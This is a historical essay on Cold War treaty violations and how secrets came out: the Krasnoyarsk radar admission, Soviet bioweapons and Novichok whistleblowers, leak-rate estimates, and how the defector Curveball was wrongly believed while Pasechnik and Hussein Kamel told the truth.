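The United States raised the radar in the treaty's consultative commission and asked the Soviet Union to stop building it. In January 1984 the Reagan administration called the radar "almost certainly" a violation, and in February 1985 it dropped the words "almost certainly", according to the newspaper report *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. In 1987 the House voted unanimously to support that finding, and the Senate voted overwhelmingly to support it.

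By July 1988 Reagan's advisers were arguing about whether to call the radar a "material breach", which in international law means a violation of a provision essential to a treaty's purpose. Such a breach would have entitled the United States to suspend some or all of the ABM Treaty. Opponents pointed out that no American agency wanted to suspend anything, so the declaration might only make Washington look weak. But both options in the paper Colin Powell gave Reagan included refusing to sign START until Moscow dealt with the radar.

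The threat to the ABM Treaty was also serious for Moscow, which wanted to use the treaty to hold back the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for missile defenses in space. The unfinished Krasnoyarsk radar was giving the treaty's American critics their best argument for abandoning it.

Moscow tried to trade the radar for American concessions. In 1987 Soviet officials offered to stop construction if the United States stopped upgrading its radar at Fylingdales in England. Moscow argued that this upgrade and another at Thule in Greenland broke the treaty. Washington replied that the treaty allowed modernizing radars at existing sites, although Zimmerman thought Thule was "almost surely" a violation. In July 1988 the Soviets offered to dismantle Krasnoyarsk if the Americans would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle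 Radar Facility*.

That September, Shevardnadze proposed turning the site into an international space research center. He asked Shultz to "imagine" that the radar was a violation, without conceding that it was. A second State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*, from the next session, shows that the Soviets wanted to destroy only the transmitter's antenna and keep the buildings. The Americans insisted that both the transmitter and the receiver be removed.

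Soviet officials announced a halt to construction in October 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). Another report in the paper gives October 1988, which must be wrong because American officials were already discussing the halt in July 1988. In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to Bush that he would take the radar down without conditions, and Shevardnadze told Baker the same thing at Jackson Hole.

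### The speech of 23 October 1989

A month later Shevardnadze told the Supreme Soviet, the country's legislature, that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid, directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". He said the legislators should have taken an interest in who had decided to build the radar and spend millions of rubles on it, but he named nobody. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* gives the fullest account.

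His account of what the leadership knew is harder to believe. He said it had taken "some time" to learn the whole truth about the station, and that the leaders "finally" understood it was in the wrong place. The Harvard Crimson's *Soviet Minister Sees End to Warsaw Pact* (1989) reported that he said Gorbachev's government needed four years to determine this. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* translated the phrase as four years to "sort out matters", and reported that the leadership had known about the violation for some time.

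Checking the radar's location against the treaty required only a map and one sentence of the text, not four years, and Katayev had done so within two years of Gorbachev taking power. Shevardnadze also implied that the military had misled civilian leaders about what the radar could do. That may well be true, but it would explain only why they believed the story that it was for tracking satellites. They had probably known for at least two years that the radar was a serious legal problem, and had spent much of that time bargaining over it.

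Shevardnadze said openly that the decision to dismantle the radar would save the ABM Treaty, clear the way for START, and give Moscow the legal and moral right to demand answers about Thule and Fylingdales. The admission also helped him at home, where he used the radar to argue that the legislature should have more say in defense decisions, and answered complaints, apparently from the military, that he was forgetting Soviet interests. In Washington, a senior State Department official called the statement "encouraging" and said such candor increased American confidence.

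The admission did little harm to Moscow, which had already promised to dismantle the radar. The radar had never worked, and Brezhnev's government had decided to build it. In the same speech, Shevardnadze condemned the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan, saying that he and Gorbachev had learned of it from the radio and newspapers. Both the radar and the invasion were already widely known, and he could blame them on his predecessors.

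### Why admit the radar and deny the germ weapons?

Shevardnadze told the legislature that the new Soviet foreign policy stood for "eternal values like honesty, loyalty and decency" (*Speech to the Plenary Session of the Supreme Soviet*, 1989). He said this in the month Pasechnik defected, about nine months before his denial to Baker.

The most obvious difference between the radar and the biological program is that outsiders could see the radar. Denials had become damaging, because the Americans had accused Moscow publicly and were holding up a treaty it wanted. They raised the biological program privately and threatened much less. If Shevardnadze had admitted to that program, he would have revealed something most people didn't know about.

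He would also have been admitting to something his own government was still doing, so he could hardly have presented it as Brezhnev's old mistake.

Admitting to the radar also earned Moscow trust because other governments could watch the demolition. Soviet leaders could reasonably have expected an admission about germ weapons to do them more harm and earn less trust, since it would have led to demands to enter military laboratories.

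Visibility may not be the whole explanation. By the summer of 1990 Gorbachev was politically weaker and might have found it harder to give up even a visible radar. But the difference in visibility had already mattered for years, since the Americans had been able to steadily press Moscow about the radar from 1983 onward.

### What the admission added to the satellite evidence

Shevardnadze's speech ended the legal argument. Satellite pictures had shown the radar's location, orientation and close resemblance to other early-warning radars, but Moscow could still insist that this one had a different purpose. After the speech, neither Moscow nor the American politicians who had accepted that claim could defend it.

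After the admission, Washington still had to watch the site to find out whether the Soviets were keeping their promise to dismantle the radar. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* reports that the work began only in May 1990, seven months after the admission, and cites an American source as saying that evidence of it had appeared only in recent days.

Shevardnadze also did not explain why the government had chosen an illegal site. Podvig, drawing on Russian military histories, later wrote that Moscow had hoped to avoid the treaty by classifying the radar as a space-tracking station. An insider could have told the Americans about that plan when the government approved it in September 1979, almost four years before the satellite found the radar. Construction probably did not start until early 1981, so Washington could have objected before anything was built.

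## Why did insiders speak only when the Soviet state was weakening?

No insider seems to have warned the Americans about the Krasnoyarsk radar before their satellite found it. The germ weapons program had been illegal for more than 14 years when Pasechnik defected, and the chemists had spent eight years on binary Novichok weapons when Mirzayanov published his first article. All the famous disclosures came between October 1989 and the end of 1992, which makes it look as if the Soviet Union had to start falling apart before anyone would talk.

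Pasechnik and Mirzayanov both spoke before the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, and the officers who ran the military's germ laboratories stayed silent long afterward. The collapse therefore only partly explains when insiders spoke.

| Case | Start | First insider disclosure | Public knowledge | Official admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons program | March 1975, when the BWC came into force | October 1989 (Pasechnik, to Britain) | US accusation in January 1984; Pasechnik's own account in January 1993 | April 1992 |
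| Sverdlovsk anthrax accident | April 1979 | 1990s, though émigrés reported deaths in October 1979 | October 1979 | 1992 |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | About early 1981 | None before the admission; a satellite found it in July 1983 | August 1983 | October 1989 |
| Novichok agents | March 1983, when Moscow ordered binary versions (no treaty yet banned them) | October 1991 (Mirzayanov, in a newspaper) | October 1991, and more widely from September 1992 | None; Russia denied the program in 2018 |

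News of the Sverdlovsk accident got out within six months, while Brezhnev was still in power, probably because the victims included ordinary townspeople. The program behind it stayed hidden far longer. Moscow, London and Washington all kept quiet about Pasechnik's evidence, so Russians heard about the program from Yeltsin before Pasechnik's account could reach them.

### What kept people quiet

Biopreparat made it hard for insiders to take evidence out. Alibek describes a review meeting at Obolensk in November 1989, attended by more than fifty senior scientists and officials. Nobody could bring a bag into the room. Guards collected everyone's notes afterward, and the scientists needed special permission to see their notes again.

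In 1988 Nikolai Ustinov, a scientist at Koltsovo, died after accidentally injecting himself with Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola. Secrecy rules banned any report of the accident, but Alibek remembers that the news spread quickly through the institutes. The rules were probably better at stopping documents from leaving the institutes than at stopping staff from learning what happened inside them.

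The KGB also gave people a justification for the work. When Alibek arrived at his first weapons laboratory, at Omutninsk in 1975, he signed a secrecy pledge. A KGB officer then told him that a treaty banned biological weapons but that "we believe that the Americans are lying". The conversation took five minutes, and Alibek writes that no official ever raised an ethical question with him again.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Pasechnik and other Biopreparat scientists that nobody told them about the treaty. But Alibek was an army officer, and according to University of Maryland slides, scientists at the military's own institutes learned of it. The KGB may have told the officers but not the civilians. Zilinskas writes that all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed had attended KGB briefings about a supposed American program, which some of them found a crude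 appeal to patriotism.

The United States had itself encouraged this belief. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Richard Nixon gave up germ weapons in November 1969, they used a double agent to suggest that the country was secretly keeping an offensive program. The CIA and the National Security Council found out in early 1971, and the operation stopped by the middle of that year.

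The Federation of American Scientists, summarizing the history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, reports that the deception may have reinforced Soviet suspicions. Two years after the book came out, Leitenberg told Congress he had concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. The Central Committee papers never mention it, and none of his informants had heard of it. The KGB's lecturers never offered their audiences any evidence for the accusation, so they didn't need American help to make it.

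Many people also liked their jobs. Alibek earned as much as a government minister and had privileges that money could not buy in the Soviet Union. Pasechnik told Urban that many of his colleagues were cynical about their well-paid work and saw "no reason for us to change it".

Moral doubts were fairly common, but they seldom changed anything. Alibek came to Omutninsk with ten or fifteen other young officers. Nobody in the group left the program, although one of them, a fellow doctor named Vladimir Rumyantsev, asked Alibek, "How can we do this?" After about four months Alibek tried to get out. He wrote to his father, a wounded veteran, asking him to request a transfer for him from the defense minister, and rode a train for five hours to mail the letter where he thought the KGB was less likely to open it. The minister replied that the country could not spare the young man. Alibek felt trapped,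 but soon afterward he also felt flattered.

Leaving a weapons program could be dangerous even for someone who planned to say nothing. The New York Review of Books retells Alibek's story of a colleague called Markin, an expert in disguising the waste from fermentation plants, who retired to the collective farm where his mother lived. The local KGB commander complained about having to watch him. Some time later, according to the story, Markin went swimming after drinking and never returned. When Alibek asked whether Markin had been murdered, the only answer he got was that nobody had to worry about Markin anymore. The story doesn't prove that Markin was killed, but such stories could frighten people whether or not they were true.

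Colleagues and bosses could also suffer when someone stepped out of line. At the Moscow institute that developed Novichok, a poisoned chemist who went to the medical unit was "letting down" his chief, who would take the blame, according to a Russian magazine that Waller quotes. After Pasechnik defected, the minister of medical industry warned Alibek, who had approved the trip, that he would be the scapegoat if Gorbachev wanted one. Gorbachev didn't, but any manager who heard about the warning had good reason to refuse the next travel request.

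### What the reforms changed

Gorbachev's policy of glasnost, or openness, loosened censorship from the mid-1980s, and his government gradually let more people travel. Pasechnik needed freedom to travel much more than a free press. He asked for a trip to France from Alibek, who agreed at once and does not describe the request as unusual. Biopreparat had dealt with Western suppliers for years, and in 1976 Alibek unpacked American and Japanese fermenters at a plant in Siberia. The reforms may have made the trip easier, but it isn't clear that Pasechnik could only have made it in 1989.

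The chemists depended on the reforms much more. A few years earlier, no Moscow newspaper could have printed Mirzayanov's article. According to Waller, the chemists had first tried to raise their concerns quietly inside the system and could not bypass their superiors to reach elected leaders.

Local elections also helped, because councilors had immunity from prosecution. Two men from the Shikhany area used this immunity: Uglev and Vladimir Petrenko. Petrenko had volunteered to test a protective suit in 1982, when he was a young army lieutenant. He soon developed lung, liver and skin disorders and concluded that the army had exposed him to a new chemical agent. The army denied any connection, but Waller found that Petrenko's medical record supported his claim.

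In 1990 Petrenko learned of a plan to bring old chemical weapons to Shikhany for destruction and ran for the council of the nearby city of Volsk. After winning, he told his constituents about his illness and the weapons work still going on in the area. The army expelled him and took away his pension. When he later defended Mirzayanov and Uglev in public, the heads of the Shikhany laboratory asked their scientists to vote to strip him of his immunity. They reported a unanimous vote against him, but Petrenko's supporters counted 800 of the 1,100 votes in his favor.

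The collapse of the Soviet Union affected Alibek the most. When he resigned from Biopreparat in early 1992, its head, Yuri Kalinin, reminded him that he had sworn to serve the Soviet Union. Alibek replied that the country no longer existed: "So now I'm free." He went into private business, which gave him an excuse to go abroad, and through a friend in New York he contacted a Pentagon official he had met while touring American sites in December 1991.

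The secret police survived the Soviet collapse under new names, and the authorities could still use a man's family to keep him from leaving. Alibek writes that his telephone clicked, that policemen noted when he came and went, and that a friend from the KGB let him know he would never get permission to leave with his family. In September 1992, nine months after the Soviet Union ended, he was in New York on business. The Americans urged him to stay and let them bring his wife and children out later, but he went back for his family.

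### What they wanted and what it cost them

| Person | Reasons he gave or Waller reports | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pasechnik | Disgust with the work and a wish to stop it | Exile and a period apart from his family |
| Alibek | His career had violated his oath as a doctor | Exile; the KGB questioned nearly everyone he had worked with |
| Mirzayanov | Danger to the public and broken international promises | His job and two spells in jail |
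| Uglev | Second thoughts about his work; fear that corrupt officers would sell the agents | His job; a criminal investigation |
| Zheleznyakov | Support for Mirzayanov, after a nerve agent had ruined his own health | He risked his disability pension |
| Petrenko | The army's disregard for its soldiers and neighbors | His army career and pension |

Most of these men had a personal grievance or a fading career as well as a moral reason. Pasechnik was four years from compulsory retirement. Alibek had fallen out with Kalinin, who attached to the report on the American tour a summary claiming that it proved the United States had a weapons program. Zheleznyakov and Petrenko were seriously ill. A grievance may help explain why these six spoke when thousands of others with similar knowledge did not, but it doesn't make a disclosure false.

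The chemists faced their worst troubles after the Soviet collapse, under an elected president. Security officers also demanded documents from *Moscow News*, searched the offices of *Izvestiya* and reportedly threatened to prosecute a journalist in Saratov who had quoted Petrenko. The new freedoms allowed the chemists to speak, but doing so was still dangerous. Shevardnadze risked much less than any of them, because his government had already promised to tear down the radar.

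### Did the state have to collapse first?

People were accusing Moscow of cheating while the Soviet Union still looked strong. Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat at the United Nations in New York, defected to the United States in 1978. *Diplomat and Defector*, Commentary's review of his memoir *Breaking With Moscow*, describes him as a product of elite schools with twenty years in the profession. The University of Maryland slides cite him on how the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and the defense ministry viewed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), alongside the words "pure cynical deception".

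Shevchenko's job made it easy for him to defect but gave him little chance to see a germ laboratory. He could accuse Soviet leaders of bad faith, but such a broad accusation gave other governments no institute to inspect or scientist to question. People who knew the laboratories could rarely go abroad, so Pasechnik was valuable because he had worked in one and got to Paris.

He got there before the Berlin Wall fell and more than two years before the Soviet Union ended, while Gorbachev was still firmly in charge. Mirzayanov's first article appeared in October 1991, after the failed August coup but while the Soviet Union still formally existed. Of the men who made the main disclosures, only Alibek waited until after the collapse.

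Some insiders stayed silent even after the Soviet Union collapsed. Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that none of the military officers and officials who ran the germ program had ever spoken or written about it, except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. They had lived through the same upheaval as the scientists at Biopreparat, but the defense ministry kept its laboratories closed to outsiders and its officers employed. Biopreparat's institutes lost much of their funding and had to admit foreigners. Secrecy seems to depend more on whether the organization guarding the secret stays intact than on the strength of the state as a whole.

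### How likely was any one person to talk?

The long silence implies a rough disclosure rate, the chance that one informed person reveals a secret program in one year. Alibek puts the program's staff at more than 60,000. From March 1975 to October 1989 is about 14.6 years, so 60,000 people would have accumulated some 870,000 person-years. One of them, Pasechnik, disclosed the program decisively, which gives a rate of about 1.15 disclosures per million people per year.

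A single event isn't enough to estimate a rate precisely. If the true rate had been more than 3.7 times the estimate, the chance of waiting this long for the first disclosure would have been less than 2.5 percent. If it had been less than about 0.03 times the estimate, a disclosure this early would have been just as unlikely. The 95 percent range therefore runs from about 0.03 to 4.2 per million.

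The bigger problem is deciding whom to count, since people can't reveal a purpose they don't know.

| Who counts as informed | People | Disclosures per million people per year | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the staff | 60,000 | 1.15 | 0.03 to 4.2 |
| One in ten | 6,000 | 11.5 | 0.3 to 42 |
| The share with top clearance at Koltsovo (30 of 4,200) | About 430 | 160 | 4 to 590 |

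The one-in-ten figure is a guess. The figure from Koltsovo is more reliable, but it covers only one institute and leaves out everyone who, like Pasechnik, had worked out the purpose for themselves. Domaradskij thought almost anyone could do so.

The 60,000 figure is also too high for most of the period, because Alibek gives it for the program's peak in the late 1980s. If the staff had grown steadily from 20,000 to 60,000, the first rate in the table would be about 1.7 per million. Pasechnik's institute didn't start working in earnest until 1980, according to Urban. The estimate also leaves out everyone who gave foreign governments information that wasn't decisive, such as the sources behind the CIA's 1985 description of the reserve plants. Counting them would raise the rate.

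The defection rate almost certainly rose over time. At least two more people from the program defected by the end of 1992, or roughly ten per million people a year, about nine times the earlier rate. If defections had been equally likely at any time from March 1975 to the end of 1992, the chance of all three falling in the last 38 months would have been less than 1%.

That supports the view that something changed around 1989, but the weakness of the state may not have been the only cause. One of the later defectors came from Pasechnik's own institute and may have followed his example. Urban also thought that British and American intelligence might have recruited sources in Biopreparat once Pasechnik had shown them where to look.

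### How this compares with Grimes's model

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a general model of how long secrets last. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would have come out long ago. If N people know a secret and each has a chance p of leaking it in a year, the chance L that it has come out after t years is:

L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

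He estimated p from three American scandals. Edward Snowden exposed the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program after about six years. In the Tuskegee study, government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for 25 years after penicillin was known to work. A staff scientist exposed the FBI's use of unsound forensic science after six years. PRISM gave the lowest rate, about 4 per million people per year, and the FBI case gave a rate 60 times higher.

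Whether the long Soviet silence is surprising depends on how many people knew the secret. With 60,000 people and his lowest leak rate, Grimes's formula gives a 96 percent chance that the program would have been exposed by October 1989, and better than even odds by mid-1978, which would make the silence remarkable. With 6,000 informed people, the chance by October 1989 falls to 30 percent, and the silence is unsurprising. Grimes's lowest rate also falls just inside the range for the whole Soviet staff, so one defection can't show that Soviet scientists were more discreet than American officials.

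Grimes acknowledges that he could study only secrets that came out, which may make his leak rates too high. He thinks his other choices more than compensate, since he counted all 30,000 National Security Agency employees as knowing about PRISM when far fewer probably did. He also acknowledges leaving out people's motives and their influence on one another, which seem to have mattered a great deal at Pasechnik's institute.

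Grimes also makes mathematical mistakes. For a one-time event whose participants gradually die, he calculates that the chance of exposure rises to 38 percent after 29 years and then falls. It can't fall, because exposure is permanent. His formula also caps expected leaks at one a year, however many people are involved, so he gets nearly the same lifetime for a secret shared by 411,000 people (3.7 years) as for one shared by 714,000 (3.2 years). Neither mistake much affects the Soviet figures, because they assume a constant staff of 60,000 or fewer.

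His assumption that a single leak is enough to expose a secret and end it matters more. That is reasonable in Snowden's case, because he could go to newspapers that were free to print what he gave them. But Shevchenko's accusations did not expose Biopreparat, and Mirzayanov's first article went almost unnoticed outside his own institute. Pasechnik's defection was the most damaging leak of all, yet Alibek writes that Biopreparat went on developing new weapons for two more years.

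## How could a true defector be told from a false one such as Curveball?

Pasechnik told the British the truth about a hidden biological weapons program. Ten years later an Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, gave German intelligence a false account of another. The American government believed Curveball and used his story to argue for invading Iraq in 2003. Both men described weapons work inside civilian buildings and gave details that seemed to confirm what specialists already suspected.

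### An asylum seeker near Nuremberg

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi arrived in Germany in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that he was a chemical engineer who had graduated at the top of his class and become director of a plant at Djerf al Nadaf, outside Baghdad. The Iraqi government said the plant purified seed. According to CBS News' *Faulty Intel Source "Curve Ball" Revealed*, Alwan said trucks drove into one end of a warehouse, hooked up to hoses and pumps, brewed germs, and left through hidden doors at the other end.

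Curveball said that Iraq had built seven of these mobile units and that three had begun making agents, according to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), the team that searched for weapons after the invasion. He also named engineers and said that an accident in 1998 had killed 12 technicians.

The Germans questioned Alwan once or twice a week for about a year and a half. They would not let American officers question him, saying that he refused to meet Americans and didn't speak English. Instead they sent summaries to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, included in *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007), a collection of declassified documents, Alwan spoke English and Arabic, the Germans translated his words into German, and the Americans translated the German into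 English. An analyst in Washington who noticed an inconsistency couldn't tell whether it came from Alwan or a translator.

The Defense Intelligence Agency did not try to check who Alwan was. Its officers saw their job as passing his reports on, and left it to analysts to decide whether the reports were believable. The analysts could judge whether the technology made sense, and it did. American contractors confirmed that the design would work. But a chemical engineer could have invented a workable design, and nobody had established that Alwan held the job he claimed.

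### The warnings

Only one American met Alwan before the war. In May 2000 a Defense Department employee on loan to the CIA examined him for signs that he had been exposed to a germ weapon or vaccinated against one. The results were inconclusive. The employee noticed that Alwan had a hangover and spoke excellent English. His English should have worried people more, because it showed that one of the Germans' reasons for refusing access to him was false.

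In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite pictures of Djerf al Nadaf showed a wall across the route the trucks supposedly took. CIA analysts discounted this, suggesting that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. In April 2002 another foreign service said that much of Alwan's reporting was probably true but that some of his behavior was "typical of individuals we would normally assess as fabricators".

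That autumn Tyler Drumheller, the CIA's European division chief, had lunch with a BND representative in Washington. By Drumheller's account, the German said that Alwan was crazy and might be a fabricator. George Tenet, the CIA director, later wrote that the German denied saying this and remembered warning only that Alwan was a single source whose information nobody could verify. Even the milder warning should have kept his claims out of any confident public statement.

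The argument inside the CIA peaked at a meeting on 19 December 2002. Margaret Henoch, who worked for Drumheller, said the agency should not rely on Alwan. She said the supposed corroboration showed that he had been to the site, not that anyone had made germs there. He had also become less helpful once he had permission to stay in Germany. The CIA's leading analyst on the subject replied that Alwan's information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The official who had called the meeting deferred to the analyst.

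The next day August Hanning, the head of the BND, wrote to Tenet that the reports were "plausible and believable" but "must be considered unconfirmed". Tenet says he never saw the letter.

### Powell's speech and the missing laboratories

Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003 that an Iraqi chemical engineer had supervised one of the mobile plants, watched it produce agents and been there when the 12 technicians died. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability* quotes an e-mail in which a CIA official told a colleague who doubted Alwan that "we owe somebody a sentence or two of warning", but the newspaper found no evidence that anyone gave that warning.

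Three days after the speech, UN inspectors went to Djerf al Nadaf. They found the wall, and a second wall where Alwan had said the hidden exit doors were. They returned about three weeks later to take samples, which showed no trace of biological agents. The invasion began roughly three weeks after that.

In the spring of 2003, American and allied troops found two suspicious trailers. Alwan picked out parts in photographs of them that he said resembled those in the mobile plants he had described, and in May the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency announced that Iraq's mobile laboratories had turned up. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. It found no evidence that Iraq had ever had mobile germ plants.

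Investigators in Iraq then talked to Alwan's bosses, friends and relatives, which nobody had managed to do before the war. His employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret program began. Most of his university marks were around 50 out of 100. Travel records showed that he was abroad when the fatal accident supposedly happened. In March 2004 the Germans finally let a CIA officer question him. When he saw pictures of the wall, he accused the CIA of doctoring them and then stopped talking. The wall was built in 1997, after he had left.

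The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, the agency had forced out analysts who argued after the war that it should admit it had been duped.

In July 2004 the Senate committee found that the main judgments in the government's October 2002 estimate of Iraqi weapons "either overstated, or were not supported by" the intelligence behind them (Kerr 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). In 2005 the Silberman-Robb Commission, appointed by George W. Bush, concluded that the estimate was wrong about germ weapons mainly because it relied on Curveball.

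In a March 2011 interview for CBS News' *Iraqi defector "Curve Ball" speaks out*, Alwan admitted that his story was "not true" and said he had lied to bring down Saddam Hussein. Drumheller thought Alwan had wanted to stay in Germany, where he and his family had since become citizens. The confession is less useful than the travel records because Alwan's account of himself was still unreliable. He said he had left Djerf al Nadaf in 1994, but his former boss remembered him leaving in 1995.

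### Why analysts expected hidden laboratories

Iraq really had concealed a biological weapons program. American intelligence had badly underestimated it before the Gulf War of 1991, and Iraq did not admit until 1995 that it had put germs into weapons. The CIA lost its best source of information when UN inspectors left in December 1998. Alwan's first reports reached Washington about a year later. Charles Duelfer, a former leader of the inspections, told CBS News that Alwan was "telling everyone exactly what they expected to hear".

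The Soviet program made Curveball's story easier to believe. Inspectors who had visited Biopreparat's institutes before working in Iraq must have found an official explanation about purifying seed familiar. Alibek had also warned publicly that Soviet experts might be helping Iraq. But Iraq's own record of deception gave analysts a much more direct reason for suspicion, so the Soviet example was probably a background influence.

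CIA analysts came to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of good hiding. A CIA memorandum said that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors indicated that the mobile units were well hidden. Decades earlier, Lexow and Hoptman had made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union, arguing that a large germ weapons program would have come to light. In both cases the CIA had found little evidence, and its analysts interpreted that to fit what they already believed.

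### How Curveball compares with Pasechnik and Alibek

| Test | Pasechnik | Alibek | Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Ran one institute | Helped run all of Biopreparat | Worked briefly as an engineer at the plant he named |
| Verified job | The British confirmed his identity within hours | Americans had dealt with him as a Soviet official in 1991 | Nobody checked with his employers until after the invasion |
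| Direct questioning | Months, by British weapons specialists, with the Americans soon involved | A year, by the CIA | By the Germans only, until March 2004 |
| Independent witnesses | Alibek and others, from 1992 | Popov, Domaradskij and other scientists | Three sources with one report each, including a known fabricator and a man who later recanted |
| Physical checks | Inspectors found suspicious equipment at his institute and others | Americans saw the fermenters at Stepnogorsk | A wall blocked the trucks, and samples showed nothing |
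| What listeners wanted to hear | That British defense intelligence had been right | That Pasechnik had been right | That Iraq had resumed its program |

The useful tests of a defector's account are those that a liar would probably fail. A good fit with expectations can't separate a true defector from a false one, because all three men told their listeners something they were ready to believe. Technical detail can't either, since Alwan supplied plenty of it. Pasechnik described particular institutes, and people he had briefed toured them in January 1991. Alwan also described a real place, but satellite pictures contradicted him on a feature essential to his story.

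Basil al-Sa'ati's account should also have cast doubt on Alwan's story. Alwan had named al-Sa'ati, a scientist, as a senior official in the program, but when British intelligence found al-Sa'ati living outside Iraq, he denied everything. A guilty man would have done the same, but al-Sa'ati also pointed out that Saddam Hussein had let him emigrate in 1999, which would have been strange if he knew such a secret. Alwan hadn't known that al-Sa'ati had left, and he became nervous and less cooperative with the Germans.

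Pasechnik would not have passed every test in late 1989 either, before the visits and Alibek's defection. But the British and Americans used his information to press for inspections, whereas Washington used Alwan's to justify a war even though inspectors had already visited his plant and found nothing.

### When three reports count as one

The October 2002 estimate attributed the mobile laboratories to "multiple" sources. How much that should have impressed a reader can be worked out with odds. Suppose an analyst begins by thinking that the laboratories are as likely to exist as not, which is odds of 1 to 1. A report then arrives that is three times as likely to appear if they exist as if they don't. That figure of three is called the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says to multiply by it:

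odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

One report therefore raises the odds to 3 to 1, or a 75 percent chance. If two more people independently supply reports of the same strength, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or about 96 percent. But if all three reports trace back to one man, the second and third are just as likely to appear whether he is right or wrong, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1.

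Alwan accounted for about 100 reports on the mobile laboratories, and three other people supplied one each. One of the three came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group seeking to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The Defense Intelligence Agency warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator but did not withdraw his report. Analysts began using it again that July, and it reached both the October estimate and Powell's speech. Another of the three, an asylum seeker, retracted his claims in October 2003. Readers who saw the word "multiple" would have thought the odds were much closer to 27 to 1 than they were.

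Sources who have never met can also pick up the same rumor. *Iraq's Biowar Labs Mystery Solved* (2006) describes Leitenberg's suggestion that the idea of mobile laboratories may have begun with the UN inspector Scott Ritter. In 1998 Ritter told Ahmed Chalabi, the leader of the Iraqi National Congress, that Iraq might have such laboratories. If exiles then repeated this to Western intelligence, they were presenting an inspector's guess as evidence. That might explain the fabricator's report, but the CIA found no sign that Chalabi's group had coached Alwan.

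The starting odds matter as much as the reports. An analyst who was already confident, at 9 to 1, would reach 27 to 1 on Alwan's word alone. That initial confidence would raise the odds as much as two more independent witnesses would. Contrary evidence should lower the odds in the same way. If the wall was ten times as likely to be there if Alwan was lying as if he was telling the truth, it should have cut odds of 3 to 1 to 3 to 10, or a 23 percent chance that he was truthful. The analysts explained the wall as an Iraqi trick and so didn't lower the odds at all. All these likelihood ratios are invented for illustration, and nobody could have measured the real ones precisely.

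### Hussein Kamel told the truth and was half believed

Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons industries before he fled to Jordan in August 1995. On 22 August he met Rolf Ekeus, the head of the UN inspectors, for about three hours. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* records their conversation. No other defector in this story was as senior, and the UN could question him face to face.

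Kamel's questioners gave him one very good test. Maurizio Zifferero, of the International Atomic Energy Agency, showed him a document supposedly sent to him by an Iraqi official. The inspectors already thought it was a forgery. Kamel immediately said it was false and full of mistakes, whereas someone trying to please them might have vouched for it.

At other moments, Kamel's questioners made it too easy for him by suggesting answers. When he said that Iraq had made "very few" missile warheads for germ weapons, Ekeus suggested 25, and Kamel agreed. Iraq later declared 25, so the number was right, but Kamel's agreement added little evidence because Ekeus had suggested the number first.

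Kamel told them that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical and biological weapons. He said it had kept blueprints and molds for making missiles, and had hidden two launchers as a first step toward resuming production. Some of his answers were shaky. He first said that the germ weapons had been destroyed after inspections began, but soon afterward said that they had been destroyed before the inspectors came. He also denied that Iraq had started a crash program in 1990 to build a nuclear bomb from reactor fuel, although the Iraqi government had told the inspectors about it.

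Kamel's defection pushed Iraq to release a large store of documents and admit much more about its old program. Earlier that year, inspectors had confronted Iraqi officials over imports of far more bacterial growth medium than the country's civilian laboratories could have used. Inspectors could therefore check his account of what Iraq had made before 1991 against the import records and documents, which supported it.

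Kamel's claim that the weapons were gone was much harder to check. Ekeus thought that many had not been destroyed at the time, the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported. His doubt was reasonable, since Kamel had helped to conceal the weapons. In 2002 and 2003, George W. Bush and Powell cited Kamel's defection in making the case against Iraq, according to Democracy Now!. The public did not learn that he had also said the weapons were destroyed until a *Newsweek* reporter obtained the transcript. The Iraq Survey Group's findings later supported Kamel's claim, concluding that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991 and its biological weapons by about 1992.

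### Yellow rain and the honest witness

In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Laos and Cambodia with trichothecenes, poisons made by fungi. American reports eventually listed some 400 alleged attacks. Hmong refugees from Laos described aircraft spraying a yellow liquid that fell like rain, and handed over leaves and bark with yellow spots. Many had lived through real bombardment, and most of them probably believed what they were saying.

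In January 1982 a scientist at Britain's Porton Down laboratory examined a sample under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries later found the same in at least 100 samples. American officials replied that the Soviets must have added the pollen to carry the poison into people's lungs. Sharon Watson, an army intelligence analyst, called it a "clever mixture". The CIA's analysts later reasoned in much the same way about the wall at Djerf al Nadaf.

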